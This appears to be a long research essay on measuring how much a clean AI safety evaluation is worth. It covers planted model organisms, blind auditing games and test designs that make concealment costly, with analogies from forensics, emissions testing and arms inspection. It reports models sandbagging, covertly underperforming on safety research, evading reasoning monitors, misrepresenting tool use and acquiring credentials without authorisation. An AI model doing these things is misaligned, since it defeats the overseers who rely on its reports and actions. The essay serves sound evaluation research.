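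Yudkowsky and Soares argue that all the available tests take place before an AI is powerful enough to overcome human control, while the danger comes afterwards. A method that works on weak systems may fail on strong ones, and people might not survive the failure to learn from it. A prediction like this can be true even if nobody can safely test it in advance. If they are right, good behaviour today would be weak evidence about what happens later, because a sound model and a dangerous one would both have reason to behave well while weak.

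If, as this defence holds, good behaviour today does not count against the theory, then by conservation of expected evidence, bad behaviour today cannot count for it. Someone who cites an experiment in which a model used blackmail must also give some weight to later models that refused. Otherwise the belief rests on theoretical arguments, and its supporters should say so.

The evaluators of Opus 4.6 treated good and bad results more even-handedly. METR gave less weight to the model's passes because the model might have recognised the tests, and less weight to its lies in a simulated vending-machine business because it sometimes indicated that it thought it was in a game. Anthropic similarly says that how much an alarming audit transcript should change anyone's view of real use depends on whether a similar situation could occur there and whether the model would behave the same way.

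Apollo also said it wanted further experiments, and METR said it wanted to know how the model's awareness of being tested affected its behaviour. A finding that the model behaved equally well whether or not it recognised a test would have answered much of METR's objection, but it would not have satisfied someone who thinks a dangerous model would wait for years, or until it was certain of success, before misbehaving.

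Anthropic accepts that a misaligned model might decide it could not risk being caught and so do nothing suspicious for many months, even after release. In that case, the model's good record would not be enough to show that it was aligned. But Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that models at the level of early 2026 could reach such a strategy without earlier failures that revealed the danger.

Evidence can address part of this dispute. If the ability to hide bad goals develops gradually, weaker models should make clumsy attempts and get caught. Years of careful searching that found no such attempts would then count against the suspicion that models are hiding bad goals. If the ability could appear suddenly, or if even weak models would wait before trying, the same record would be much weaker evidence. People on each side could say which of these they expect, and at what level of capability.

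Claims of safety can also be hard to refute. METR complained that Anthropic had not said, even roughly, what kind or amount of misaligned behaviour would contradict its conclusion about dangerous goals. Opus 4.6 had sent unauthorised emails and aggressively acquired login credentials. Anthropic attributed the model's faults mainly to overeagerness to finish tasks, which fits the evidence well. But without a stated limit, the company could explain almost any fault short of open sabotage in the same way.

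A staff survey raised a similar concern. Anthropic reported that none of 16 employees thought Opus 4.6 could replace a junior researcher within three months, even with better tools. Five had originally said this was likely or already possible, but changed their answers after the company followed up. METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them. The employees may have misunderstood the question, but if Anthropic queried only the worrying answers, the follow-up could only make the result more reassuring.

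In its first review, METR objected that Anthropic's argument needed falsifiable claims about the abilities a model would require for sabotage. METR dropped this objection after Anthropic revised the argument, but in its March review it still found too few testable predictions about which long tasks Opus 4.6 could complete.

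## How can an evaluator measure what a clean result is worth?

METR could not tell how much misbehaviour Anthropic's assessment of Opus 4.6 would have missed. An evaluator can measure this by running the evaluation on planted cases, which are subjects prepared to have the feared property and hide it. One team prepares these subjects, mixes them with sound ones, and gives them all to a second team without saying which is which. The second team then evaluates them in the usual way. Laboratory scientists call planted cases positive controls, and AI researchers call planted models "model organisms", a term borrowed from biology.

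The share of planted cases that the second team misses is an estimate of how often a concealer would pass. The share of sound subjects that it wrongly flags is an estimate of how often a sound subject would fail. Together they give the likelihood ratio of a clean result:

likelihood ratio = (1 − false alarm rate) ÷ (share of planted cases missed)

### Two worked examples

Suppose the evaluation finds 6 of 10 planted cases and flags no sound subjects. Sound subjects then pass 100% of the time and planted cases pass 40% of the time, so a clean result is 2.5 times as likely for a sound subject as for a planted case. An evaluator who starts with a 50% probability that a subject is sound should raise it to about 71% after a clean result.

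Ten planted cases are too few to estimate the miss rate precisely. An evaluation that misses 70% of concealers would still find six or more out of ten about 5% of the time. With that miss rate, the true ratio would be only 1.4, and a clean result would raise the probability to 59%.

Now suppose the evaluation finds all 20 planted concealers. A clean result would still not prove that the subject is sound, because an evaluation that misses 14% of concealers would find all 20 about 5% of the time (0.86^20 ≈ 0.05). This 14% is the 95% upper bound on the miss rate. A cautious evaluator uses it, which gives a ratio of at least about 7 and a posterior of about 88%. Raising the posterior to 95% would take 56 planted cases without a miss, and raising it to 99% would take about 300. The cases also have to differ, since 20 near-copies of one concealer provide little more evidence than one.

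False alarms lower these figures, because sound subjects then pass less often.

| Planted cases found | No false alarms | 20% of sound subjects flagged | 60% of sound subjects flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | Ratio 2.5, posterior 71% | 2.0, 67% | 1.0, 50% |
| 20 of 20 (assuming a 14% miss rate) | Ratio 7.2, posterior 88% | 5.8, 85% | 2.9, 74% |

A moderate false alarm rate weakens a clean result only slightly, but weakens a flag more. In the first row, a flag proves that a subject is unsound if there are no false alarms, but makes it only 75% likely if the evaluation flags 20% of sound subjects. The mix therefore needs sound subjects, because without them an evaluation that flagged everybody would get a perfect score.

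### Mock evidence in a crime laboratory

Forensic laboratories have the same problem with their own tests. *Solving Daubert’s Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing*, a law article, argues that nobody can quantify the value of forensic evidence without knowing how often the process gives a wrong answer. Most laboratories test their analysts, but the analysts know when they are being tested and may take more care than usual.

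In September 2015 the Houston Forensic Science Center (2015) announced that it had begun to add mock samples to the ordinary work of its toxicology section. It later extended the programme to other disciplines, including firearms. Its quality staff prepare samples whose correct results they know and submit them like any other evidence. Between 2015 and July 2018, for example, they submitted 228 blood samples that contained alcohol and 89 that did not.

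By the end of 2018 the laboratory's analysts had completed 901 mock cases across several disciplines, all satisfactorily. By the same calculation as before, the 95% upper bound on the rate of unsatisfactory results is about 0.3%. This bound is for all the disciplines combined, so the rate in one of them could be considerably higher. The analysts recognised 51 of the cases, about 6%, as tests, so extra care on cases they knew were tests probably explains little of the good record.

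The firearms results show why an evaluator also has to count inconclusive results. Examiners made 570 determinations in mock cases up to June 2021, and none was unsatisfactory. But they answered "inconclusive" in about 40% of the comparisons that had a definite answer. If an AI company treated inconclusive audits as passes, a similar record would mean a miss rate of up to 40%, even if no audit gave a wrong answer.

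### Blind audits of AI models

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what it was. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three succeeded. A detection rate of 75% would give a clean result a ratio of 4. But all four teams examined the same model, so the rate reflects differences between auditors more than differences between models that conceal.

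People who have learned the answer cannot play such a game again, so Anthropic built AI agents to play it repeatedly. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts. The agent often settled on an early idea and stopped looking for others. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. Anthropic had used the same game while developing this agent, so it may do worse on an unfamiliar model. Another agent found 7 of 10 behaviours planted in other models, although a person had to read the many suspicious conversations it produced.

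AuditBench is a much larger collection, with 56 models that have planted behaviours. There are 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests. The researchers planted each one in four ways and trained the models not to admit to it. An AI investigator examined every model 16 times with each set of tools. It identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts when it could only chat with the model, and in 58.0% with the best additional tool. Averaged over all the tools, it succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest type of model to audit and 22.2% on the hardest.

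The differences between behaviours were larger still. Using chat alone, the investigator identified models that withheld information to protect animals in 60 of 64 attempts, but identified models that deferred to mistaken users in only 17 of 64. If every failed attempt had ended in a clean result, and sound models always passed, the ratio would be 16 for the first behaviour and 1.4 for the second. A clean result would then be strong evidence against the first behaviour but almost no evidence against the second.

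Better tools did not always help. When the investigator could read summaries of conversations that another auditing program had produced, it identified the deferential models in 41 attempts instead of 17. But its score on the animal welfare models fell from 60 to 37, because it followed leads from the summaries and explored less on its own.

AuditBench contains no sound models, so it cannot supply a likelihood ratio without further assumptions. The investigator also had to end every attempt with ten guesses, and an attempt succeeded if any guess was right. The investigator therefore never reported finding nothing, and it would have made ten guesses about a sound model too.

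The UK AI Security Institute included sound models in the contest described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. One team prepared two models that deliberately underperformed and three sound ones, some with odd but harmless habits, such as switching languages while reasoning. The second team spent 160 person-hours examining the five models but was not allowed to train them. It flagged all three sound models and one of the sandbaggers, and concluded that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was the other sandbagger.

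In an easier practice game, the team had also caught one of two sandbaggers but had flagged none of the three sound models. The detection rate was the same in both games, so the clean result lost its value only because of false alarms. One of the wrongly flagged models, Yew, was a copy of a model the team had been given as a trustworthy reference, altered only to look larger. The team expected more from a larger model, so Yew's ordinary mistakes looked deliberate.

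In a second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. It now identified Cedar as a sandbagger and cleared one sound model, but it lost confidence in its correct verdict on the other sandbagger, so it judged only two of the five models correctly. After learning the answers, the researchers found that more training of this kind would probably have exposed that sandbagger too. They warn, however, that succeeding when they already knew the answers is weak evidence that a blind team would have succeeded.

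Anthropic's staff did better in January 2026 when auditing models that had not learned to hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) prepared three models that sabotaged Anthropic's work and two that did not. An automated agent generated about 2,100 test conversations. A researcher who judges models in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to reach a verdict, and classified all five models correctly.

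Working alone, the agent exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It found incriminating conversations with the other two but left those conversations out of its overall reports. The two saboteurs' average scores did not stand out either, possibly because all five models, including the two sound ones, misbehaved erratically in many other conversations. The researcher caught these two by reading the conversations with the highest scores for worrying behaviour. Treutlein and colleagues think the agent would have succeeded alone if the sound models had behaved as well as the Claude models that Anthropic had released.

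Catching all three saboteurs is limited evidence that the audit is reliable, because an audit that misses 63% of such saboteurs would still catch all three about 5% of the time. The saboteurs were also more like the crude violators in the earlier three-type example than the concealers, so the experiment mainly supports the claim that a clean audit rules out crude violators.

The table gives these results as likelihood ratios. Where an experiment did not measure false alarms, the ratio is calculated as if there were none, so it is probably too high.

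| Audit | Planted cases found | Sound models flagged | Ratio of a clean result | Posterior from a 50% prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human teams, one model | 3 of 4 attempts | Not measured | 4 | 80% |
| Single AI agent, same model | 13% of attempts | Not measured | 1.1 | 53% |
| AuditBench, chat only | 35.5% of attempts | Not measured | 1.6 | 61% |
| AuditBench, best tool | 58.0% of attempts | Not measured | 2.4 | 70% |
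| UK practice game | 1 of 2 | 0 of 3 | 2 | 67% |
| UK main game, first phase | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 | 0 | 0% |
| UK main game, second phase | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 | 0.7 | 40% |
| Anthropic's saboteurs, agent and researcher | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 | At least 1.6 if there are no false alarms | At least 61% |

It is sensible to conclude from the first phase of the UK game that the audit had shown no ability to tell sandbagging models from the others. Taken literally, the results would mean that a pass proves sandbagging, but five models are too few to support that conclusion.

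### Are planted concealers easier to catch?

Someone deliberately made each planted model misbehave, but evaluators mostly want to know about models that come to misbehave during ordinary training, without anyone intending it. If planted models are easier to catch, the measured detection rates are too high for these other models, and a clean result is worth less than the table suggests.

Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* describes a simple classifier that read the internal activity of a model deliberately trained to be deceptive. The classifier almost perfectly separated the programming questions that the model would answer with insecure code from those it would answer safely. Anthropic left open whether this would work on a model that had become deceptive on its own.

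Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the method of planting a quirk matters. They used seven methods to train 61 small models, each to have one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. For each quirk, they adjusted the training so that nearly all the versions showed it about equally often, because models that showed it more often would have been easier to catch.

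One tool for interpreting a model's internal activity identified the quirk 41.1% of the time on average. The rate was only 10.8% when the researchers had blended the quirk into a stage of the model's original training, which is closer to how a natural fault would arise. If these figures are treated as detection rates, a clean result would have a ratio of 1.7 in the first case and 1.1 in the second. Shuffling the order of the training data made little difference, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

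An evaluator cannot correct for this with a standard discount, because the methods ranked differently from quirk to quirk and sometimes between the two base models. The models were also small and their quirks were harmless, so the effect on a large model with a dangerous fault could be bigger or smaller.

The error can also go in the opposite direction. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found in *How to train your model organism* that planting a behaviour often damages the rest of the model. In a sample of 80 published models, the quality of ordinary conversation had fallen to about 86% of the original model's. The researchers then planted the same behaviours by a gentler method. One of the nine tools they tried improved most at revealing the hidden behaviour in the models whose general abilities recovered most. These are correlations, but they suggest that some planted models are harder to read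 than an undamaged model with the same fault would be.

The UK institute's researchers likewise expect errors in both directions. Their sandbaggers had learned to underperform directly, without needing to reason about it, so they left no written plan for an auditor to find, whereas a natural sandbagger might leave one. On the other hand, a natural sandbagger's hidden skill might be harder to bring out through training.

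Auditors in a game may also search harder and raise more false alarms than usual, because they know that some of the models are probably planted. Houston avoids this by hiding its mock cases among real ones. An AI company could do the same by occasionally sending a planted model through its normal pre-release checks without telling the auditors.

#### What evaluators can do about it

Sheshadri and colleagues recommend planting cases in many different ways, since nobody knows which will best resemble future models. A cautious evaluator could then rely on the lowest detection rate. For AuditBench that rate is 22.2%, so a clean result has a likelihood ratio of at most 1.3 and raises a 50% prior only to 56%. Evaluators can also create a hard case by instructing a strong model to hide something. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that, when researchers told them to, the company's models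 could evade monitors that read their reasoning. But a model that developed concealment on its own might be harder to catch than any of these.

Evaluators can also measure how realistic their planted cases are. Houston's analysts recognised about 6% of the mock cases, so nearly all passed for real ones. Wang and colleagues propose comparing a planted model's knowledge, conversation, reasoning and internal activity with the original's. If the two models differ in ways unrelated to the planted fault, auditors may be detecting side effects of the planting. Passing this check shows that the planted model resembles an ordinary one, but not that it resembles a natural concealer, because nobody has a collection of natural concealers for comparison.

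The remaining doubt limits what planted cases can establish, however many the evaluator uses. If there is some chance that natural concealers always escape an evaluation that catches planted ones, the evaluator has to average the two miss rates, as in the table for the evaluation that found 20 of 20.

| Chance that natural concealers always escape | Ratio and posterior after finding 20 of 20 | Highest possible ratio and posterior |
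|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.2, 88% | No limit |
| 10% | 4.4, 82% | 10, 91% |
| 50% | 1.8, 64% | 2, 67% |

An evaluator who thinks there is a 50% chance of this can never be more than 67% confident, even after thousands of planted cases with no misses. At that point, investigating whether the results transfer is more useful than planting more of the same cases.

The most direct way to measure a clean result's worth is to check whether monitors catch faults that nobody planted. GPT-6 Astra's covert underperformance on safety research is a useful example because OpenAI's staff noticed it without the monitors' help. If evaluators counted only the faults that a monitor had discovered, its detection rate would always appear to be 100%.

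One such case is far too few to estimate a detection rate, but companies could preserve models with natural faults and include them in later blind audits. Human auditors who had read about a fault would no longer be blind to it, so this would work best with newly discovered faults or with AI investigators that had no information about the faults being tested.

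## Which test designs make concealment difficult or costly?

Planted cases only measure how strong the evidence from a clean result is. To strengthen that evidence, an evaluator has to make a concealer less likely to pass without making sound subjects fail.

### Testing where the subject does not expect it

American regulators approve cars using a laboratory test in which the car stands on rollers and follows a fixed sequence of speeds. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them on five California routes that covered motorways, city streets and hills. California's own laboratory also tested two of the cars. The table compares the cars' emissions of nitrogen oxides, a group of polluting gases, with the legal limit.

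| Car | In the laboratory | On the road |
|---|---|---|
| A | About half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| B | Just over a third of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| C | Not tested there | At or below the limit, except on hills (about 10 times) |

Innocent explanations for the gap between laboratory and road emissions fit cars A and B poorly. Neither car reported a fault. The road tests began with warm engines, while the laboratory test includes a cold start, when emissions are usually higher. Car B also met the limit on flat motorway in cruise control, so its equipment could work outside the laboratory. The gap still does not prove cheating, since hills are hard on an engine and car C also exceeded the limit on hills.

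WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identifies the two cars as Volkswagens. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the company had installed software that detected emissions tests and turned on the full emissions controls only during them. In normal driving, the affected cars emitted up to 40 times the limit.

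The researchers did not need to know how the software worked, because it detected laboratory conditions, which were absent on the road. Other manufacturers may have done something similar. The ICCT, the research group that had commissioned the 2014 study, examined European diesel cars built before on-road testing began there in 2017. Using its own thresholds, it found suspicious emissions in 77 to 100% of tests and vehicle averages. On-road testing keeps its advantage only while it stays unpredictable, because manufacturers could design software to recognise a route that regulators always used.

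### Replaying real conversations

A new AI model has no ordinary use to measure before its release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI's deployment simulation approximates that use with users' past conversations with an older model. The researchers remove identifying information from recent conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. Another model checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about the use of tools. The rate of each kind is a forecast that OpenAI can compare with the new model's real conversations after release.

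OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. The typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate was 10 in 100,000, the forecast might have been 15 or about 7. In 13 cases, the rate of some forbidden content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulations predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, while OpenAI's existing tests, which use deliberately difficult prompts, did so in 7.

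For one model, GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model, partly because many rates hardly changed. The worst error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browsing tool as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real software environments, which engineers can probably reduce.

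The simulated conversations were much harder to recognise as tests than traditional tests were. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of them as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and nearly all of the traditional tests. The model explicitly mentioned a test of its alignment in its reasoning in 26.8% of tests for scheming, but in fewer than 0.02% of either real or simulated conversations.

Programming work is harder to simulate, because a model may open files, run commands and contact other systems hundreds of times. Letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore has another model generate realistic responses to these actions, with access to a copy of the original files. In an early version, a judge shown a real and a simulated run mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. Improvements raised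 this to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

OpenAI found that the newer GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed signs of suspecting a test in 9.6% of simulated programming tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original work. The judge picked the simulated run as real 42.6% of the time. OpenAI considers the judge's figure more informative, because several different models had produced the original work. But the judge was GPT-5.6 Sol, and a stronger model might notice clues that Sol missed. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model voiced suspicion, Astra still received about 57% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. Voiced suspicion therefore does not explain Astra's better result, although unstated suspicion still could.

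Outside evaluators rarely have access to a company's private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried the same method with about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were typically within a factor of three of the real rates, but the errors were about 37 times as large for six kinds of misbehaviour connected with using tools and carrying out longer tasks as for the others. WildChat contains little such work. Most of its conversations are short, and about 3% consist of a single greeting.

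More fundamentally, both versions can only reveal what a model does in situations that earlier users created. A model that would misbehave only after gaining access to some new system will pass, even if it doesn't suspect a test.

### Inspecting at random and without warning

An evaluator can also tell the subject that inspections will happen but keep it from knowing when. Suppose a factory gains 1 unit on each day that it breaks a rule undetected and loses 9 units if an inspector catches it. If inspectors come on a random 10% of days and always find violations, the factory gains nothing on average by cheating. If they come more often, it loses. If they made the same number of visits on a fixed schedule, every tenth day, the factory could cheat safely on the other nine. Inspectors who find only half of violations have to come on more than 20% of days to make the factory lose by cheating.

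Game theorists call this an inspection game, because the inspector's best choice also depends on the factory's. Suppose a visit costs the inspector 1 unit and a missed violation costs 20. If the factory never cheated, the inspector would save money by staying away, and then the factory would start cheating. In equilibrium, the inspector visits on 10% of days and the factory cheats on 5%. Skipping a visit then has an expected cost of 1 unit (5% of 20), the same as making one. A heavier fine would reduce the number of visits, but the factory would cheat as often as before.

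An inspector who can make a binding promise does much better. If the factory knows inspectors will come on a random 11% of days whatever happens, it has no reason to cheat, and the inspector's average cost falls from 1 unit a day to 0.11. The promise is hard to keep after a long run of clean visits, when each further visit looks like a waste of money.

Random sampling also shows how much a clean result means. Suppose a share v of all items are in violation, and an inspector who examines a violation recognises it with probability d. If the inspector draws n items at random from a large number, then:

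P(finding at least one violation) = 1 − (1 − vd)^n

The table gives the sample needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

| Share of items in violation | Inspector recognises every violation | Inspector recognises half |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

A clean sample of this size has a likelihood ratio of about 20 against violations at that rate or above, and would raise a 50% prior against them to about 95%. It is much weaker evidence against rarer violations. The same formula applies to AI conversations. A fault that occurs in 0.003% of replies has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in the 100,000 that Sheahan and Carroll sampled, but one that occurs once in 10 million replies has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a million.

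Sampling also works poorly against a single hidden object. If a country has 1,000 buildings and one contains a forbidden stock, searching 59 at random will find it about 6% of the time. The inspectors in Iraq had this problem with chemical weapons. For sampling to work, the subject must also be unable to move a violation out of the way once an inspection begins.

An AI company can go further and check every item, as OpenAI now does for Astra's external work that involves tools. Checking everything does not raise d, the chance of recognising a violation, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed Astra's poor work on safety research. The deterrent effect on an AI model is also doubtful, because nobody knows what a model would count as a penalty. And some violations would do so much harm that finding them afterwards would be too late.

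### Tests in which faking leaves a trace

Some tests catch a concealer through the act of concealment, as when a patient who feigns an impairment scores below chance. Suppose a psychologist shows a patient 50 pictures, then presents each one beside a new picture and asks which is familiar. A patient who remembers nothing should get about 25 right. The probability of getting k or fewer right by guessing is:

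P(score ≤ k) = [C(50,0) + C(50,1) + … + C(50,k)] ÷ 2^50

C(50,i) is the number of ways to get exactly i of the 50 answers right. A faker, by contrast, might remember every picture and deliberately choose the wrong one 70% of the time.

| Score | Patient who is guessing | Faker who is wrong 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 or lower | 10.1% | 95.2% |
| 17 or lower | 1.6% | 78.2% |
| 15 or lower | 0.3% | 56.9% |

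If the psychologist flags scores of 17 or lower, this faker is about 48 times as likely to be flagged as the guessing patient. A score above 17, the favourable result, is about 4.5 times as likely from the guessing patient as from the faker. It therefore raises a 50% prior that the patient is guessing rather than faking to 82%.

If a faker deliberately scores at chance, the likelihood ratio of a pass falls to 1. The psychologist can make faking harder by choosing a test that looks difficult but is easy even for people with genuine memory problems. If these patients usually get 45 answers right, a score of 25 is also suspicious, so the faker has to know how real patients perform. But a higher threshold also flags more genuine patients whose memory is unusually bad.

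An AI model that hides a skill can make the same calculation as the faker. Evaluators can instead give it two versions of a task that differ only in something that should not affect performance. OpenAI measured Astra's covert underperformance this way. To avoid a gap between its scores, a model hiding a skill would have to do equally badly on both versions, including the one on which it wants to do well. It could avoid detection if it recognised the pair as a test, so this design still works best when the tasks look ordinary.

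### Evidence that the subject does not control

On-road instruments exposed Volkswagen because the company's software could not change their readings. Such evidence is especially valuable when combined with an ordinary test. Suppose two tests each miss 30% of unsound subjects and never flag sound ones. A pass on one has a likelihood ratio of 3.3 and raises a 50% prior to 77%. A second pass adds nothing if the same trick defeats both tests. If the misses are independent, however, only 9% of unsound subjects pass both, so two passes have a likelihood ratio of 11 and raise the prior to 92%.

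Beyond an AI model's actions, the most accessible evidence is the reasoning it writes before acting. Sheahan and Carroll measured how much this reasoning contributes by hiding it from the model that graded the replies. The average error of their forecasts for misaligned behaviour rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error roughly tripled for one kind of misbehaviour, concealing uncertainty from the user. Reasoning seems to matter most when the fault is that the model withheld something it knew, which is also the kind of fault that an evaluator who expects concealment is looking for.

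Written reasoning has become less reliable as evidence. OpenAI reports that Astra can control its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol could, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. The company has seen no sign that the model hides messages in ordinary-looking text, so it thinks evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. Most of its findings come from experiments in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring, so they are weak evidence of how often it would do so unprompted. Even so, written reasoning is no longer an independent record if the model can control what it contains, and OpenAI concludes that evaluators need methods that do not depend on it.

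A model's internal activity is harder for it to control than its outputs, but the classifiers that read this activity have been shown to work only on models that researchers deliberately made deceptive. For now, a result that shows no sign of deception supports other evidence but cannot replace it.

### Costly signals

All these designs rely on the evaluator's actions, but a sound subject can sometimes help by doing something that a concealer would lose too much by copying. If copying is easy, both kinds of subject act alike (a pooling equilibrium), and the evaluator learns nothing from the behaviour. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), the political scientist Andrew Kydd studied how two states that distrust each other can avoid this problem. He found that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of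 cooperation.

*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) gives a simple version of the model. Each of two states either cooperates or competes, without knowing whether the other is benign or hostile. If both cooperate, a benign state gets 2 units and a hostile one gets 1. A state that competes while the other cooperates gets 1 if it is benign and 2 if it is hostile. A state that cooperates while the other competes loses 1, and if both compete, both get 0. They play twice, and the stakes in the first round may be smaller or larger than in the second.

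Suppose each state thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the other is benign, and will cooperate in the second round only with a state that cooperated in the first. The table shows what a state can expect over both rounds if other benign states cooperate in the first round and hostile ones do not.

| First-round stakes (second round = 1) | Benign: cooperate at first | Benign: compete at first | Hostile: cooperate at first | Hostile: compete at first |
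|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 1.00 | −0.33 | 2.00 |

When the first-round stakes are low, a hostile state gains by pretending to be benign, so cooperation is weak evidence that a state is benign. When the stakes are very high, even a benign state will not risk cooperating. When they are in between, from 0.67 to 2 with these payoffs, only benign states cooperate, so cooperation is a completely credible signal.

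Kydd showed that such a range exists however little the states trust each other, as long as the first step is small enough. But the range can be very narrow. If each state thinks the other is only 10% likely to be benign, the first-round stakes in this example have to be between 0.20 and 0.25, and real governments do not know each other's payoffs that precisely.

Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people, mostly students, who played for small sums of money. Across all levels of trust, benign players sent fewer than 60% of the cooperative signals when the first-round stakes were lowest and nearly 85% when they were highest. Since about half the players were benign, the signal's likelihood ratio rose from below 1.5 to between 5 and 6. Benign pairs were most likely to end up cooperating at intermediate stakes, as Kydd had predicted.

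But they cooperated much less often than the model predicts. When initial trust was low, 60 to 80% of benign pairs failed to cooperate in the second round, even at intermediate stakes. Students playing for a dollar may not behave like governments, but the result suggests that a sound subject can send a credible signal and still not be believed.

### South Africa's nuclear disarmament

South Africa is the best-known case of a state that disarmed and then convinced inspectors. On 26 February 1990 President F. W. de Klerk ordered the destruction of six nuclear weapons and a partly built seventh, according to NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear security. The country built and dismantled them in secret.

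In September 1991 South Africa agreed to IAEA inspections and submitted a list of its nuclear material that did not mention its weapons. The Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* reports that by September 1992 the inspectors had found "apparent discrepancies" in the uranium balances of two enrichment plants, though their report did not mention a weapons programme. De Klerk did not tell Parliament about the weapons until March 1993, after which the inspectors began to check his account.

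South Africa gave inspectors far more than it had to. In *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, Kelley (2023), who took part in the work, calls the inspections there "voluntary transparency visits" and describes those in Iraq as confrontational. South African officials opened thousands of pages of documents to the inspectors, according to South African History Online. This openness was needed because South Africa, like Iraq, had destroyed records of its programme. In August 1994 the IAEA confirmed that South Africa's nuclear weapons no longer existed.

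A confession alone would not have been enough, because a state would lose little by admitting to six bombs in order to hide a seventh. But each bomb had contained an estimated 50 to 60 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, so a seventh would have left a gap of roughly that size in the accounts. By September 1993 the IAEA had found that the amount the pilot enrichment plant could have produced was consistent with South Africa's declaration, once inspectors included the uranium from the weapons. Opening the plants and documents was therefore much riskier for a state still hiding a bomb than for one that was not. That difference in risk made openness a credible signal, but only because inspectors could check what they were shown against physical evidence.

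The IAEA reported that it had found "no indication" that sensitive weapons components remained in usable form, and one of its officials later pointed out that the wording was deliberate. The agency first gave South Africa its broader assurance, that all the country's nuclear material was in peaceful use, for the year 2010. South Africa's openness also had limits. International inspectors verified the end of its nuclear programme but not of its biological and chemical programmes, and the Carnegie Endowment noted in 2004 that the country had still not published its exact stock of nuclear material.

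It is hard to see how an AI model could send a comparable signal, because its developer can already inspect it and decides what it may do, so the model has little to open up or risk. A developer has more to lose. OpenAI published forecasts and checked them after release, exposing a 21-fold error that it could have kept to itself. This practice would do more harm to a company with more to hide. But the company also chooses what to measure, so this is a weaker signal than giving outsiders free access.

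### Designing a test that subjects will try to falsify

An evaluator may have to accept that subjects will tamper with a test. In *Test Design under Falsification*, Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022) work out the best test for an evaluator who knows what tampering costs. They assume that the subject can secretly change what the test measures, and that larger changes cost more. Emissions tests are one of their examples.

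Perez-Richet and Skreta's first recommendation is to make the pass mark stricter than the real standard. Suppose the legal limit for a car is 100 units of pollution, and hiding each unit costs the manufacturer 2% of what approval is worth. If the test requires a reading of 50 or less, the manufacturer of a car that emits 110 would have to hide 60 units, which would cost more than approval is worth (120% of its value). The manufacturer of a car that emits 80, which is legal, only has to hide 30 units, at a cost of 60%, so it will hide them and pass. Every car that meets the legal limit then gets approval and no other car does, even though some of the passing results are false. Perez-Richet and Skreta call this productive falsification.

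If hiding each unit of emissions costs only 1% of the value of approval, and the test cannot demand a reading below 50, the strict pass mark is no longer enough. The manufacturer of a car that emits 120 could fake a reading of 50 at a cost of 70% of that value and keep the remaining 30%. The best test therefore gives such a car a 30% chance of approval when it is tested honestly, so the manufacturer gains nothing by cheating. The evaluator knowingly approves a few bad cars to keep all the bad ones from faking a perfect result. If faking is cheaper still, the evaluator must also refuse some sound cars, and if it costs nothing, the test is worthless.

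Volkswagen was close to that last case. Once the company had written the software, it could use it in another car at almost no cost, though it risked getting caught. A stricter laboratory limit would have done little, since both cars would have passed even if the limit had been 40% lower. Perez-Richet and Skreta find that detecting falsification helps most in this situation. An evaluator who can see how much a subject has tampered can discount a good result more when there was more tampering, which gives the subject a reason to stop. Comparing laboratory results with road measurements is one way to detect tampering, and comparing test results with real use could do the same for AI models.

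### What each design assumes

| Design | What has to be true | How a concealer could still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Testing in ordinary use, or a close copy | The subject cannot tell the test from real use | Wait for a situation that the test does not include |
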